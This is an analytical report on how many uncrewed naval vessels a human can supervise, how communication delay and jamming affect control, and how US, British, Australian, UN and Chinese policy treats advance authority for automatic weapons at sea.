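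One operator could control more vessels if each interaction were shorter. Strachan describes a $100 million prize from the US Defense Innovation Unit for software that turns spoken or written orders into tasks for several vehicles at once. If a sentence replaced a series of menus and cut the interaction from 30 seconds to 10, the formula would allow 28 vessels instead of 10. But Strachan warns that language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions, and that a small difference in phrasing could change what a vehicle does. A careful operator would want to check the software's interpretation before approving it, and that would use up some of the time saved.

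Another way is to give orders to a group. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) reports on field exercises run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which one "swarm commander" carried out missions with a mixed swarm at US Army urban training sites. The researchers measured the commander's workload because of a general concern that so many robots would overload one person. Giving each of 100 robots 30 seconds of attention would take 50 minutes, so the commander chooses the mission instead of judging each robot's action, much as a captain does when writing doctrine statements for Aegis. The exercises took place on land, so they are weak evidence for boats spread over many miles of sea.

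### Waiting for an answer

The fan-out formula assumes that vessels take turns neatly. In practice several may ask for a decision at once, and the operator has to answer them one after another. The simplest queueing model gives the average time from a vessel's request to the end of the operator's decision:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of requests the operator can clear per minute and λ is the number that arrive per minute. If a decision takes 20 seconds on average, μ is 3. If each vessel asks once in five minutes, ten vessels send 2 requests per minute, so W is 1/(3 − 2), or one minute.

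| Vessels | Requests per minute | Share of time the operator is busy | Average time to clear a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 33% | 30 seconds |
| 10 | 2.0 | 67% | 1 minute |
| 12 | 2.4 | 80% | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 14 | 2.8 | 93% | 5 minutes |
| 15 | 3.0 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 10 vessels to 14 makes the delay five times as long, even though the operator takes no longer to decide each request. At 14 vessels, a request waits 4 minutes 40 seconds for the operator, who then takes 20 seconds to decide, so timing only the operator's decisions would miss nearly all of the delay.

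Small savings in decision time also matter more when requests queue. With 14 vessels, the hypothetical decision aid from the previous section, which cuts a decision from 20 seconds to 12, would reduce the average time from five minutes to 27 seconds. A second operator sharing the queue would reduce it to 26 seconds without new software. Both options keep a human in the loop for every request.

In the model, requests arrive at random, decision times vary widely around their average, and a vessel keeps sending new requests while an earlier one is unanswered. If vessels instead stopped and waited for each answer, the queue could never be longer than the number of vessels, and the delays near the bottom of the table would be shorter. An attack would make delays longer, because an enemy can cause many requests at once. If ten vessels met hostile boats at the same time, the operator would answer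 the last request after about 200 seconds, even if the previous hour had been quiet.

### Supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight

Some of the best naval evidence on the limit concerns missiles. Older Tomahawk cruise missiles followed a fixed course after launch. The Tactical Tomahawk can be given a new target in flight, which Cummings describes as a major shift in the operator's job from launching a weapon to supervising it. She studied this job with a two-screen simulator. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map, and the controller monitored the missiles and redirected them as the battle changed. Some of her work also added instant messages to represent the other things a real controller has to read.

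In one experiment, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. The missiles flew themselves, but participants had to reassign them to briefly available targets while also doing secondary tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, participants performed significantly worse on three measures and were less aware of what was happening. The researchers compared this result with air traffic control, where controllers handling 17 aircraft had done worse than those handling 10 or 11.

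The experiment also found that performance fell significantly once people were busy more than about 70% of the time. In the queue example, an operator is busy 67% of the time with ten vessels and 73% with eleven, so the 70% limit allows about ten vessels, well below the fifteen at which the queue becomes impossible. The same limit would reduce the number of vessels in the first fan-out example from ten to seven.

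These numbers do not apply directly to boats. A boat may need attention more often than a missile because it has to avoid fishing boats and can stall in the water. But a patrol boat can stop and wait for the operator's answer, while a Tomahawk keeps burning fuel. The Navy participants make the result more relevant than a test with students, but they worked in a simulation, where targeting mistakes could not kill anyone.

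Military Times describes a 2022 Navy exercise in which uncrewed vessels identified training targets and relayed the information to command centres ashore. The Navy argued that the extra sensors could help crewed ships get into position sooner, a gain in tempo that does not depend on letting the boats fire. The article does not give the ratio of operators to vessels, which is needed to test the formula.

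### When the answer cannot reach the vessel

For surface vessels, the delay in the communications link is usually small. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 km up, takes roughly a quarter of a second to arrive, so a question and answer take about half a second. A boat at 35 knots moves 9 metres in that time. The delay makes it harder to steer around an obstacle by remote control but adds almost nothing to a 20-second decision.

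Distance limits direct radio control of uncrewed vessels. The horizon limits many radio links as it does a ship's radar, so an antenna 16 m above the sea on a ship can communicate directly with one 2 m up on a boat up to about 22 km away. Beyond that, they need a satellite or an aircraft to relay the signal, and an enemy can attack or jam the relay. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that the *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier strike group has deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel, though the Navy has not identified the vessel or its payload. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, told a symposium that methods proven in Ukraine would be much harder to use across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific.

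Under water the delay is much longer. Most radio signals fade within a few metres of seawater, so vehicles communicate mainly by sound, which travels at about 1,500 m/s. A request from a vehicle 10 km away takes 6.7 seconds to reach the operator, and the reply takes just as long. The exchange therefore takes at least 13 seconds, or 33 seconds if the operator needs 20 seconds to decide. A ship moving at 20 knots would travel about 340 metres in 33 seconds.

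Sound also carries little data. In a story by Strachan, a watch officer identifies an undersea intruder from pictures, with the help of software, and approves an attack on it. The pictures reach the officer through a laser link and a seabed cable, and only the short order to strike travels part of the way by sound. This would keep a human in the loop, but only near a cable laid and equipped in advance.

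Jamming can block an order as well as delay it. Suppose an operator sends an order every ten seconds for a minute, and each attempt has a chance p of getting through. The chance that all six fail is (1 − p)⁶. Under light jamming, with p at 0.5, the order fails to arrive less than 2% of the time. Under heavy jamming, with p at 0.1, it fails 53% of the time. In practice, a jammer that blocks one attempt will probably block the next, so repeating the order may help less than this calculation suggests.

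A slow decision and a lost link therefore have different effects, which also depend on the human role.

| Human role | If the operator is slow | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The weapon waits and may lose its target | The weapon does not fire |
| On the loop | The weapon may fire before the operator objects | The weapon may fire with nobody able to stop it |

A human on the loop is effectively out of the loop when the link to the vessel is lost, so an enemy who jams the link removes the safeguard against a mistaken attack. If the vessel has a human in the loop, jamming stops it from attacking. Commanders can decide in advance what a vessel may do when communications fail, but without knowing what it will encounter.

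### Ukraine's remotely piloted boats

Ukraine has fought much of its naval war with uncrewed craft that people steer from a distance. Ryan's *The Corsair Strikes* describes a fleet built from 2022 onwards out of small boats, explosives, outboard motors and remote-control kits. In a raid on the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in Crimea, uncrewed boats and aerial drones struck a minesweeper and a frigate at anchor. Between late January and early March 2024, Ukraine's boats sank a corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship. Russia moved the core of its Black Sea Fleet to Novorossiysk.

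An operator who steers a boat continuously has no time to control another, so the fan-out is one. Six boats attacking together would need six operators, unless software held some of them on course while people steered the rest. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026) credits Ukraine with control beyond the horizon and swarming tactics that overwhelm defences. Boats that swarm need not be autonomous, since several people can each steer one. Neither Ryan nor The Maritime Executive reports that the boats' software selected targets, and it is unclear from their accounts how much the boats now do without an operator.

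Ukraine's campaign is nonetheless strong evidence that a force can keep people at the controls and still sink warships, although cruise missiles did some of the damage, hitting a submarine and a landing ship in dry dock. As long as the link holds, a remote pilot can follow a ship that turns away, or choose another if the first is already sinking. A broken link meant the loss of a boat and some explosives, which Ukraine could afford, whereas a similar failure in a destroyer's missile defence could mean the loss of the ship and her crew.

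### The Corsair in the war with Iran

The United States first confirmed using armed USVs in the current war on 12 July 2026, when three Corsairs struck Bandar Abbas, Iran's main naval base on the Strait of Hormuz. The Corsair, made by the Texas company Saronic, is a 24-foot boat that can carry up to 1,000 pounds of sensors or explosives and reach about 35 knots. CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) describes the boats as one-way attack drones and the strike as successful, but does not explain who or what steered the boats.

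New Atlas's *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* (2026) says the boats approached from different directions "under autonomous control" and cites CENTCOM, but CENTCOM's published statement does not make that claim. The article also credits the strike to Task Force 59, the Navy's uncrewed systems unit in Bahrain. The Aviationist (2026), however, cites a US defence official who told USNI News that CENTCOM ran the operation directly, without Task Force 59 or the Navy. This disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the rest of New Atlas's account.

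The boats could have attacked under remote supervision or autonomously, since gCaptain reports that a Corsair can operate in both ways and carries satellite communications. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, it can also reportedly coordinate attacks with other boats and navigate without communications or satellite positioning. CENTCOM's video includes footage from a camera on one Corsair during its final approach, which the boat must have transmitted over a working link before it exploded. Somebody may therefore have been able to watch the attack live, but the video does not establish whether anyone was steering or could have called it off.

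Human approval probably did not delay this attack. The target area was a fixed part of the port, and the submarine shown in the video was hanging in a maintenance gantry. A Corsair at full speed takes nearly three hours to cover 100 nautical miles, so a commander had far longer to approve the target than a destroyer has to respond to a missile. A person watching the final approach could still have been useful if, for example, a civilian boat had moved alongside the pier.

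The strike was also an easy test of the link. The Maritime Executive infers from the daylight timing that surface vessels could by then operate at the base with little opposition. US airstrikes had already destroyed coastal radars and air defence sites nearby. The video ends with the explosions, so it does not show how much damage they did. Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, told Military Times that there was not yet enough evidence of a meaningful change in how navies use USVs for strikes.

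A month earlier, a Corsair had picked up two US Army aviators after their Apache helicopter went down off Oman. New Atlas calls this an autonomous rescue, but both experts consulted by BBC Verify (2026) thought a person had probably steered the boat manually to the crew's exact position, and one suggested a joystick was used. Their view is informed guesswork, but the reasoning is sound, because the last few metres next to people in the water need close attention and leave little room for error. The survivors climbed aboard, and a helicopter later lifted them off in a safer place. Manual control probably made the boat more useful here, but it would also have tied one person to one boat.

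The number of operators needed grows with the fleet. Saronic said it had built its 300th Corsair by May 2026. With 300 at sea at once, each watch would need 30 operators if each person supervised ten boats, 150 if each supervised two, and 300 if every boat needed its own pilot. A navy that buys hundreds of these boats may therefore need hundreds of people to supervise them, depending on how often the boats need help.

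### A drifting submersible and a boat under tow

In September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had captured a US uncrewed submarine at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian state media identified it as a Dive-LD, a 19-foot vehicle made by the US company Anduril that can work for up to ten days without returning to base. Reuters could not independently verify the account (*Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). A Pentagon spokesperson replied that an underwater drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier while surveying the area, and that it was an older model with no classified sonar or radar. Soha's *Iran 'đập hộp' tàu lặn mới thu giữ*, a Vietnamese news report, cites Navy officials as saying the Iranians seized it while it was adrift on the surface.

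According to the American account, the vehicle failed before the Iranians took it, so neither a slow decision nor jamming explains the loss. It is unclear from the official statements whether operators still had contact with it or when they noticed the fault. If its propulsion had failed, it could not have acted on an order to leave, and operators could only have helped by sending a ship or aircraft to recover it before the Iranians arrived. A ten-day endurance implies a very long neglect time, but only while the vehicle works. A longer neglect time also means that a fault may go unnoticed for longer, unless the vehicle can report it.

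The following week, CENTCOM announced that US forces had destroyed two small Iranian boats that were trying to take a Saildrone, a surveillance boat about 25 feet long that can operate by itself. Associated Press' *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (2026) also gives an Iranian version, in which an attack on two fishing boats left several fishermen missing. The CENTCOM spokesman did not say who identified the boats, who approved the shots or which weapon fired. If the Iranian version is right, US forces misidentified the boats, the same kind of error that killed the passengers of Flight 655. The Saildrone's cameras might have helped settle the question, but CENTCOM's statement, as AP reports it, includes no footage.

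Days earlier, the Revolutionary Guards had also claimed to have hit a Saildrone, which they identified as hull number 5838 (Naval Today, *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports*, 2026). The CENTCOM spokesman later said all its surface drones "remain fully accounted for". That contradicts any suggestion that a boat was captured or missing, but a damaged boat could still be accounted for.

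A seizure attempt in August 2022 shows more clearly what people could do. An Iranian support ship attached a line to a Saildrone in the Gulf and began towing it away. The Hill's *Navy says Iranian ship tried to capture unmanned drone in Gulf* reports that the Navy observed the attempt and sent a helicopter and the nearby patrol ship USS *Thunderbolt*. The Iranians disconnected the line and left the area four hours later, and no shots were reported. Days later, an Iranian frigate hauled two more Saildrones out of the Red Sea and returned them the next day after US prompting, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

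In the Gulf incident, the Navy knew what was happening and had hours to act. The Saildrone could do little about a tow line, so the outcome depended on whether a crewed ship was close enough. People also had reason to hold back, since losing a boat with no classified information aboard would do much less harm than a fight between two navies. An armed vessel with permission to defend itself might have resolved the incident faster but also started that fight.

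### Collisions in US Navy tests

The US Navy's 2025 trials illustrate an attention problem that can arise even without an enemy. In a July test off California, a Saronic boat stalled. Reuters reports that officials were scrambling to fix a software fault when a second boat, made by BlackSea Technologies, hit the first one's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the second boat approaching at high speed while the first lay adrift.

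The people supervising the test already knew that something was wrong, but their attention was on the boat that had stopped. Reuters does not establish whether the same team controlled both boats or whether anyone had a working command to stop the second, so it is unclear whether the collision resulted from a late human decision, a failed link or software that did not recognise the obstacle. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), drawing on the Reuters investigation, attributes the wider run of accidents to software problems, communication failures and human error, but does not say how much each contributed.

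An operator would have had little time to prevent the collision once the boats were close. A boat at 35 knots covers 18 metres a second, so an operator who needed 20 seconds to notice the danger and give an order would have to start when the boats were 360 metres apart. In the queue example with ten boats, the average request takes a minute, and the boat would travel more than a kilometre in that time. Avoiding collisions is therefore a task for onboard software, while people set the minimum distance between boats and check beforehand that each boat can detect a stationary vessel.

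DroneXL (2025) describes an accident some weeks earlier, in a separate test, when a BlackSea craft under tow behaved unexpectedly. Reuters reports that the captain of a support boat went into the water. The captain was close enough to see the craft and faced no satellite delay or jamming, but he still did not have control of it. A supervisor needs a stop command that works even when the main software has failed. On a boat under tow, this may have to be a switch that cuts power to the engine.

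## Giving authority before the fight

A long queue of requests or a jammed link matters less if the commander has already decided what a vessel may do. Delegated authority is permission given in advance for a unit or machine to act within stated limits without asking. It removes nearly all the human delay from an engagement, but the commander has to judge targets before they appear.

### A missile-defence rule for one night

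The doctrine statements that captains enter into Aegis are rules of this kind. Suppose the captain of a destroyer escorting a carrier expects sea-skimming missiles from the east overnight. Under the invented rule below, the ship fires five seconds after a track meets every condition.

| Condition | Rule | Sea-skimming missile | Friendly fighter | Airliner on its usual route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
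| Height | Below 150 m | 4 m | 100 m | 10,000 m |
| Speed | Above 250 m/s | 290 m/s | 260 m/s | 240 m/s |
| Direction | Will pass within 2 km of the ship | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Area | Within 25 km, to the east | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time | 02:00 to 06:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Target type | In the air, with no friendly IFF reply | No reply | Friendly reply | Civil reply only |
| Result | | Ship fires | Ship holds fire | Ship holds fire |

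The height and speed limits each protect the airliner, so an error in one would not kill its passengers. The fighter, which is flying home fast, and low to stay under enemy radar, is protected only by its IFF reply. If its transponder alone fails, the fighter meets every condition and the ship fires.

The watch team might still prevent this. A radar 16 m above the sea can detect a fighter flying at 100 m from about 58 km away. The fighter then takes about two minutes to reach the 25 km limit, which is long enough to make enquiries if someone is watching the radar. Once it crosses the limit, the team has five seconds to stop the launch. After that, a 900 m/s interceptor takes about 20 seconds to reach the fighter, and the team could still destroy the interceptor on the way.

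The risk also depends on how long the permission lasts. Suppose a friendly fighter approaches like this once every six hours, and the reply fails on one flight in a hundred. If the permission lasts ten days, there are 40 approaches, and the chance that the ship fires on at least one fighter is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. If it lasts four hours one night, the chance is under 1%.

A second check helps only if it does not fail at the same time as the first. If the rule also excluded aircraft that report their position over the Link 16 data link, and the link failed one time in twenty, the ten-day risk would fall to 2%. But on *Gettysburg*, the IFF and the data link were both faulty on the same night. With the link down and the ship's own equipment missing 60% of friendly replies, five such flights would raise the risk to 99%.

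The captain could instead add a condition that the ship first detected the track inside 30 km. This would rule out firing on the fighter, but also on a missile that flew high before dropping towards the sea. The condition would also fail on a ship whose radar had just come back to full coverage, because every nearby aircraft would look newly arrived.

The permission lapses at 06:00, and before then a sailor can suspend it by ordering the system to hold fire, or the captain can by turning the firing key to red. Software could also suspend it whenever the IFF equipment fails a self-test. But an enemy who could cause that failure by jamming could then switch off the ship's automatic defence, so the crew would need to be ready to approve shots individually.

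A rule for firing on attacking aircraft is harder to write because it can't rely on a low height limit. Suppose the captain allows the crew to fire on any fast aircraft that is heading for the ship outside the published airways and sends no friendly military reply. An airliner that leaves its airway to avoid a storm could meet all these conditions. Testing the rule against local traffic, as Galluch's crew did, would reveal the problem only if an airliner happened to divert during the test.

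### The US Navy's Delegated Autonomy Levels

Unlike the captain's rule, which controls a weapon, the US Navy's Delegated Autonomy Levels concern how much a whole unit may decide without asking its superiors. They come from the Fighting Instructions, a strategy that Admiral Caudle released in February 2026, and range from conditional execution to full tactical autonomy. Judging by their names, the lowest level lets a unit act when conditions set by its commander are met, and the highest lets it choose its own tactics to achieve the commander's aim.

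The levels build on mission command, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces to the Prussian Army. A commander explains the operation's purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, then trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve it. "Autonomy" here means the subordinates' freedom to make those decisions, which has little to do with how automated their weapons are. A destroyer with full tactical autonomy could still have an officer approve every missile, while one under close control from a flagship could have Phalanx in automatic mode.

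A unit's level of autonomy depends on its competence. The U.S. Navy's *C-NOte #4* (2026), a message Caudle sent to the fleet in January, describes a command framework that "aligns delegated autonomy level to demonstrated situational competency". The wording suggests that authority varies by situation, so a crew might have wide authority in air defence and much less in hunting submarines. But the message does not describe the tests or name the officer who judges them. *Gettysburg* would have been a difficult case, because her crew had trained for air defence but had barely practised with the strike group she was defending.

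The levels matter most when communications fail. According to Caudle's message, the framework lets units keep operating "under contested conditions", which would include jamming. A ship that loses contact with its commander would therefore keep fighting within the authority it already has, guided by what it knows of the commander's aim. Not having to ask permission saves time, and acting on existing authority may be the only way to act at all. But while contact is lost, a superior who learns something new, such as a ceasefire, cannot tell the ship.

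The message is much less clear about how this applies to uncrewed vessels. It includes robotic and autonomous systems in the Navy's future battle groups but does not explain whether an autonomy level would belong to a boat's software, its remote operator or the crewed ship that launched it. If the level belongs to the software, the Navy would have to decide how to assess a program's competence and whether an update cancels the result. The message does not specify whether a high level includes permission to fire. It also leaves open whether a boat keeps its level after losing its link, when it would have only the instructions its designers and operators gave it and no crew to consider what the admiral would want.

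These gaps partly reflect the kind of document Caudle wanted. Fabey (2026), in *West 2026*, reports that Caudle described the Fighting Instructions as a framework and deliberately left out some theatres and platforms. In *U.S. Navy Fighting Instructions with the Chief of Naval Operations* (2026), a transcript from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, he calls them a strategic document. In March, he said he expected to issue an order assigning the resulting tasks within about a week. He also said the Navy still had to work out the most effective way to deploy uncrewed systems and would have to adjust how it certifies forces built for a particular problem.

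### Directive 3000.09

A vessel's weapons must comply with the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, whatever authority the Navy gives the vessel. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It centrally requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level can differ between weapons and situations, and that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. A captain who decides where, when and against what a weapon may fire can therefore satisfy the requirement without approving each shot.

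The directive adds conditions like those in the invented rule. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A boat that has lost its link cannot get that input, so it would have to end the engagement.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. The directive also exempts several kinds of weapon. The most important exemption for warships covers operator-supervised systems that defend a crewed platform against time-critical or saturation attacks. Phalanx fits this description well. The exemption applies only to "materiel targets", meaning objects rather than people,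 but these could include crewed aircraft.

The 2023 text has a similar exemption for supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A USV's gun that fires by itself at incoming drones could therefore be exempt from the senior review, provided an operator can intervene. Jamming would remove that supervision. The exemption would not cover a boat sent out to find and attack enemy ships by itself.

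Crews must follow the law even when their weapons are exempt from the senior review. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official working on the policy, described the 2023 revision to reporters as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements," according to Breaking Defense. A larger change may be coming. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by late November, though it could have issued one without announcing it.

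The main dispute is over what the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, says people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for an update rather than a complete rewrite. CSIS wants the definition to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. On a warship, that could bring some decision aids under the same policy as the missiles they recommend, even if an officer approves every shot.

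Congress may also put parts of the policy into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a defence bill would require human judgment and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Like the directive, the bill does not explain what that judgment would involve. The reporting requirement might be more useful for comparing people with software, because it could supply some of the missing records of automatic engagements.

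### Britain and Australia

Britain states more directly that limits set beforehand can count as human involvement. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepts that this could be either real-time supervision or preset operating limits.

The British government has also said it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. Yet several Royal Navy ships carry Phalanx guns, which have an automatic mode. This is consistent with the government's statement if setting the gun's limits and watching it count as human involvement. Under the US definition, the same gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon with a supervisor. A difference in stated policy may therefore have little effect on how crews use these weapons.

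Australian military doctrine, as quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, gives a commander responsibility, authority and accountability, and treats control as a narrower authority over how others carry out orders. Hepworth and colleagues propose extending this idea of command to machines. They argue that the usual demand for "meaningful human control" assumes machines that need constant direction, and would replace it with "meaningful human command", in which people set the purpose and limits beforehand.

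Their proposal is not Australian government policy, and the comparison with human subordinates has weaknesses that they partly acknowledge. They rate several principles of mission command as both "yes" and "no" for machines, depending on context. A junior officer can notice that the reason for an order has disappeared, but the software running the invented rule would fire at the friendly fighter even though the captain's purpose was to protect the carrier and its aircraft.

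### Who must judge the target at sea

Under the law of war, the duty to check a target falls on people. The *San Remo Manual* (1994), a widely used restatement of the law of naval warfare by lawyers and naval experts, requires those who "plan, decide upon or execute" an attack to take all feasible measures to find out whether anything other than a military objective is in the area. When a captain activates an automatic rule, much of that work has to happen beforehand, by checking flight schedules, friendly routes and the condition of the ship's equipment.

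The duty doesn't end when the captain activates the rule. According to the manual, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the harm to civilians would be excessive. This is difficult if nobody is watching or the order to stop cannot reach the weapon. Under the manual, attackers who doubt whether a vessel or aircraft in a protected class, such as a civil airliner, is contributing to the enemy's military action should also presume that it is not. A rule that treats a missing friendly reply as grounds to fire could reverse that presumption for an airliner, unless the rule's other conditions exclude airliners.

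### Whether an uncrewed boat is a warship

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry external marks of its nationality, be under the command of a commissioned officer and have a crew under military discipline. A USV can easily meet the first two requirements. Whether it can meet the other two depends on whether the officer and crew must be aboard.

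Whether an uncrewed boat counts as a warship matters because warships have rights that other vessels lack, such as stopping and searching merchant ships in wartime. Many lawyers also think only warships have the right to carry out attacks at sea. One solution is to interpret "crew" to include remote operators, though that becomes less convincing if the boat spends days without contact. Another is to treat the boat as equipment belonging to the warship that controls it.

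A one-way attack boat such as the Corsair is easier to classify as a weapon because it resembles a torpedo, which also has no crew. An armed patrol boat that sets its own course and returns to port fits that category less well. Unarmed boats have some protection even if they are not warships, because other states may not seize government vessels on non-commercial service in peacetime. The United States could claim that immunity for the Saildrone that Iran took in tow in 2022. In a war, the enemy may capture military equipment, so the status of the submersible Iran says it seized in September 2026 depends partly on whether the two countries were then at war.

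### What the 1907 rules on mines accept and forbid

The closest legal precedent for an uncrewed weapon without a working communications link is Hague Convention VIII of 1907. It accepts that a navy may lay mines that explode without further human approval, but restricts how it does so.

| Weapon or use | What the convention requires |
|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine | It must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it |
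| Anchored contact mine | It must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose |
| Torpedo | It must become harmless if it misses |
| Contact mines off an enemy's coast or ports | The navy may not lay them solely to intercept commercial shipping |
| Anchored mines left without surveillance | The navy must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs permit |

The convention mentions only automatic contact mines, because modern influence mines did not yet exist. Lawyers generally apply its principles to newer mines too. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had breached the principles behind the convention by laying mines in Nicaraguan waters without warning other countries' shipping.

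These rules govern how long a mine stays dangerous, where a navy may lay it and what other sailors are told about it, but they do not require anyone to look at the ship that sets it off. A navy could apply similar rules to a USV that loses its link by having it disarm after an hour or stay inside an announced zone. An attacker would be reluctant to announce a zone, however, because doing so would give away the boat's position. The convention does not expressly cover USVs, so such rules would have to come from a navy's own policy or a new agreement.

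### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed such an agreement for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will instead spend two years developing an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding.

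Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the text became weaker overnight. At about 2:00 it still contained a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

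Løvold, who supports a treaty, considers the result empty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding agreement was still possible. The text creates a process with a deadline but lets any opponent veto the outcome, so both descriptions fit. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that existing law continues to apply in the meantime.

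The talks may affect ship defence less than their title suggests. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A system that fires at sea-skimming missiles under a preset rule would probably only be restricted, but an armed boat searching a wide area for small craft would be harder to defend as predictable. The ICRC's categories and the expert group's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", both leave open whether a decision made hours before firing is enough.

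### Does advance authority count as human control?

The main objection is that nobody judges the actual target. Anews explains that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. On this view, the captain in the invented example decided only what a target would look like, and no one decided to shoot down the friendly fighter that matched that description.

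The objection is weakest for missile defence. A captain would want to stop any enemy missile flying at the ship, so judging the whole class in advance leaves little to decide about each one. The conditions must still separate missiles from everything else, so the failed IFF reply is a more serious problem for the captain than the absence of a person approving the shot. An officer relying on the same faulty reply might also fire.

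The objection is much stronger for aircraft and boats with people aboard. Of two boats of the same size approaching at the same speed, one may carry attackers and the other fishermen, and an enemy crew may surrender. No one can judge this in advance because the facts do not yet exist. A rule that covers such targets needs a person to look at each one, unless the area is so well controlled that no civilian or friendly craft could plausibly be there.

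Supporters of advance authority can reply that individual approval is often no better, as on *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg*. A captain who spends weeks writing and testing a rule may consider more possibilities than an officer with 20 seconds. That is a good reason to prepare carefully, but it does not show that preparation can replace a later check. The officer may learn something the captain could not have known when writing the rule, such as a pilot's radio report that his transponder has failed.

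Advance authority therefore gives humans control only while someone can still learn of such a change and act on it. On the destroyer, the watch team can turn a key, and the permission expires at dawn. A distant armed boat may have the same rule but no communications link, so its commander can control it only through the limits set before it left. If those limits are wrong, the commander may not find out until after the boat has fired.

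## How far adversaries delegate, and whether the faster side wins

People who want to give machines more authority often argue that a fleet that waits for human approval will lose to a rival whose weapons fire without it. There is little public evidence of how far rival navies delegate. Analysts have to infer how crews would use their weapons in a war from government statements at the UN, photographs of the weapons on ships, and articles by military academics. Some of the boldest claims rest only on the word of Western officials or of companies selling automation.

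### China

Chinese military writers use "intelligentized" for a form of war in which AI runs through weapons, intelligence and command. China's 2019 defence white paper said it was on the horizon. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), an early study of this literature, Elsa Kania found that some writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow, so that people would have to leave many decisions to machines. These writers were debating the future, and their articles do not determine how a warship's crew sets its weapons. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that other Chinese experts saw serious technical obstacles to using AI in war.

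Official Chinese statements favour human control but still allow a lot of autonomy. In 2018, China told the UN talks that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, though not their development. Its position paper defined these weapons by five features: they are lethal, need no human intervention during the whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can learn to exceed what people expect of them. A gun like Phalanx falls outside that definition because a sailor can order it to hold fire, and so would almost any weapon a navy would want to buy. A Chinese paper from 2021 requires human control and the ability to suspend a weapon at any time, which a human on the loop can satisfy. In 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement doesn't cover conventional missiles.

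Chinese destroyers carry rapid-fire 30 mm guns, the Type 730 and Type 1130, that do the same job as Phalanx. Outsiders can safely infer that these guns can fire automatically, because their targets arrive within seconds, but don't know how often crews use that mode. China also has a large stock of sea mines, which operate with no human in the loop. A state shipbuilder exhibited an armed uncrewed vessel of about 500 tonnes in 2024, and the PLA paraded large uncrewed submarines through Beijing in 2025. The displays show that China builds such vessels, but not who would approve their shots.

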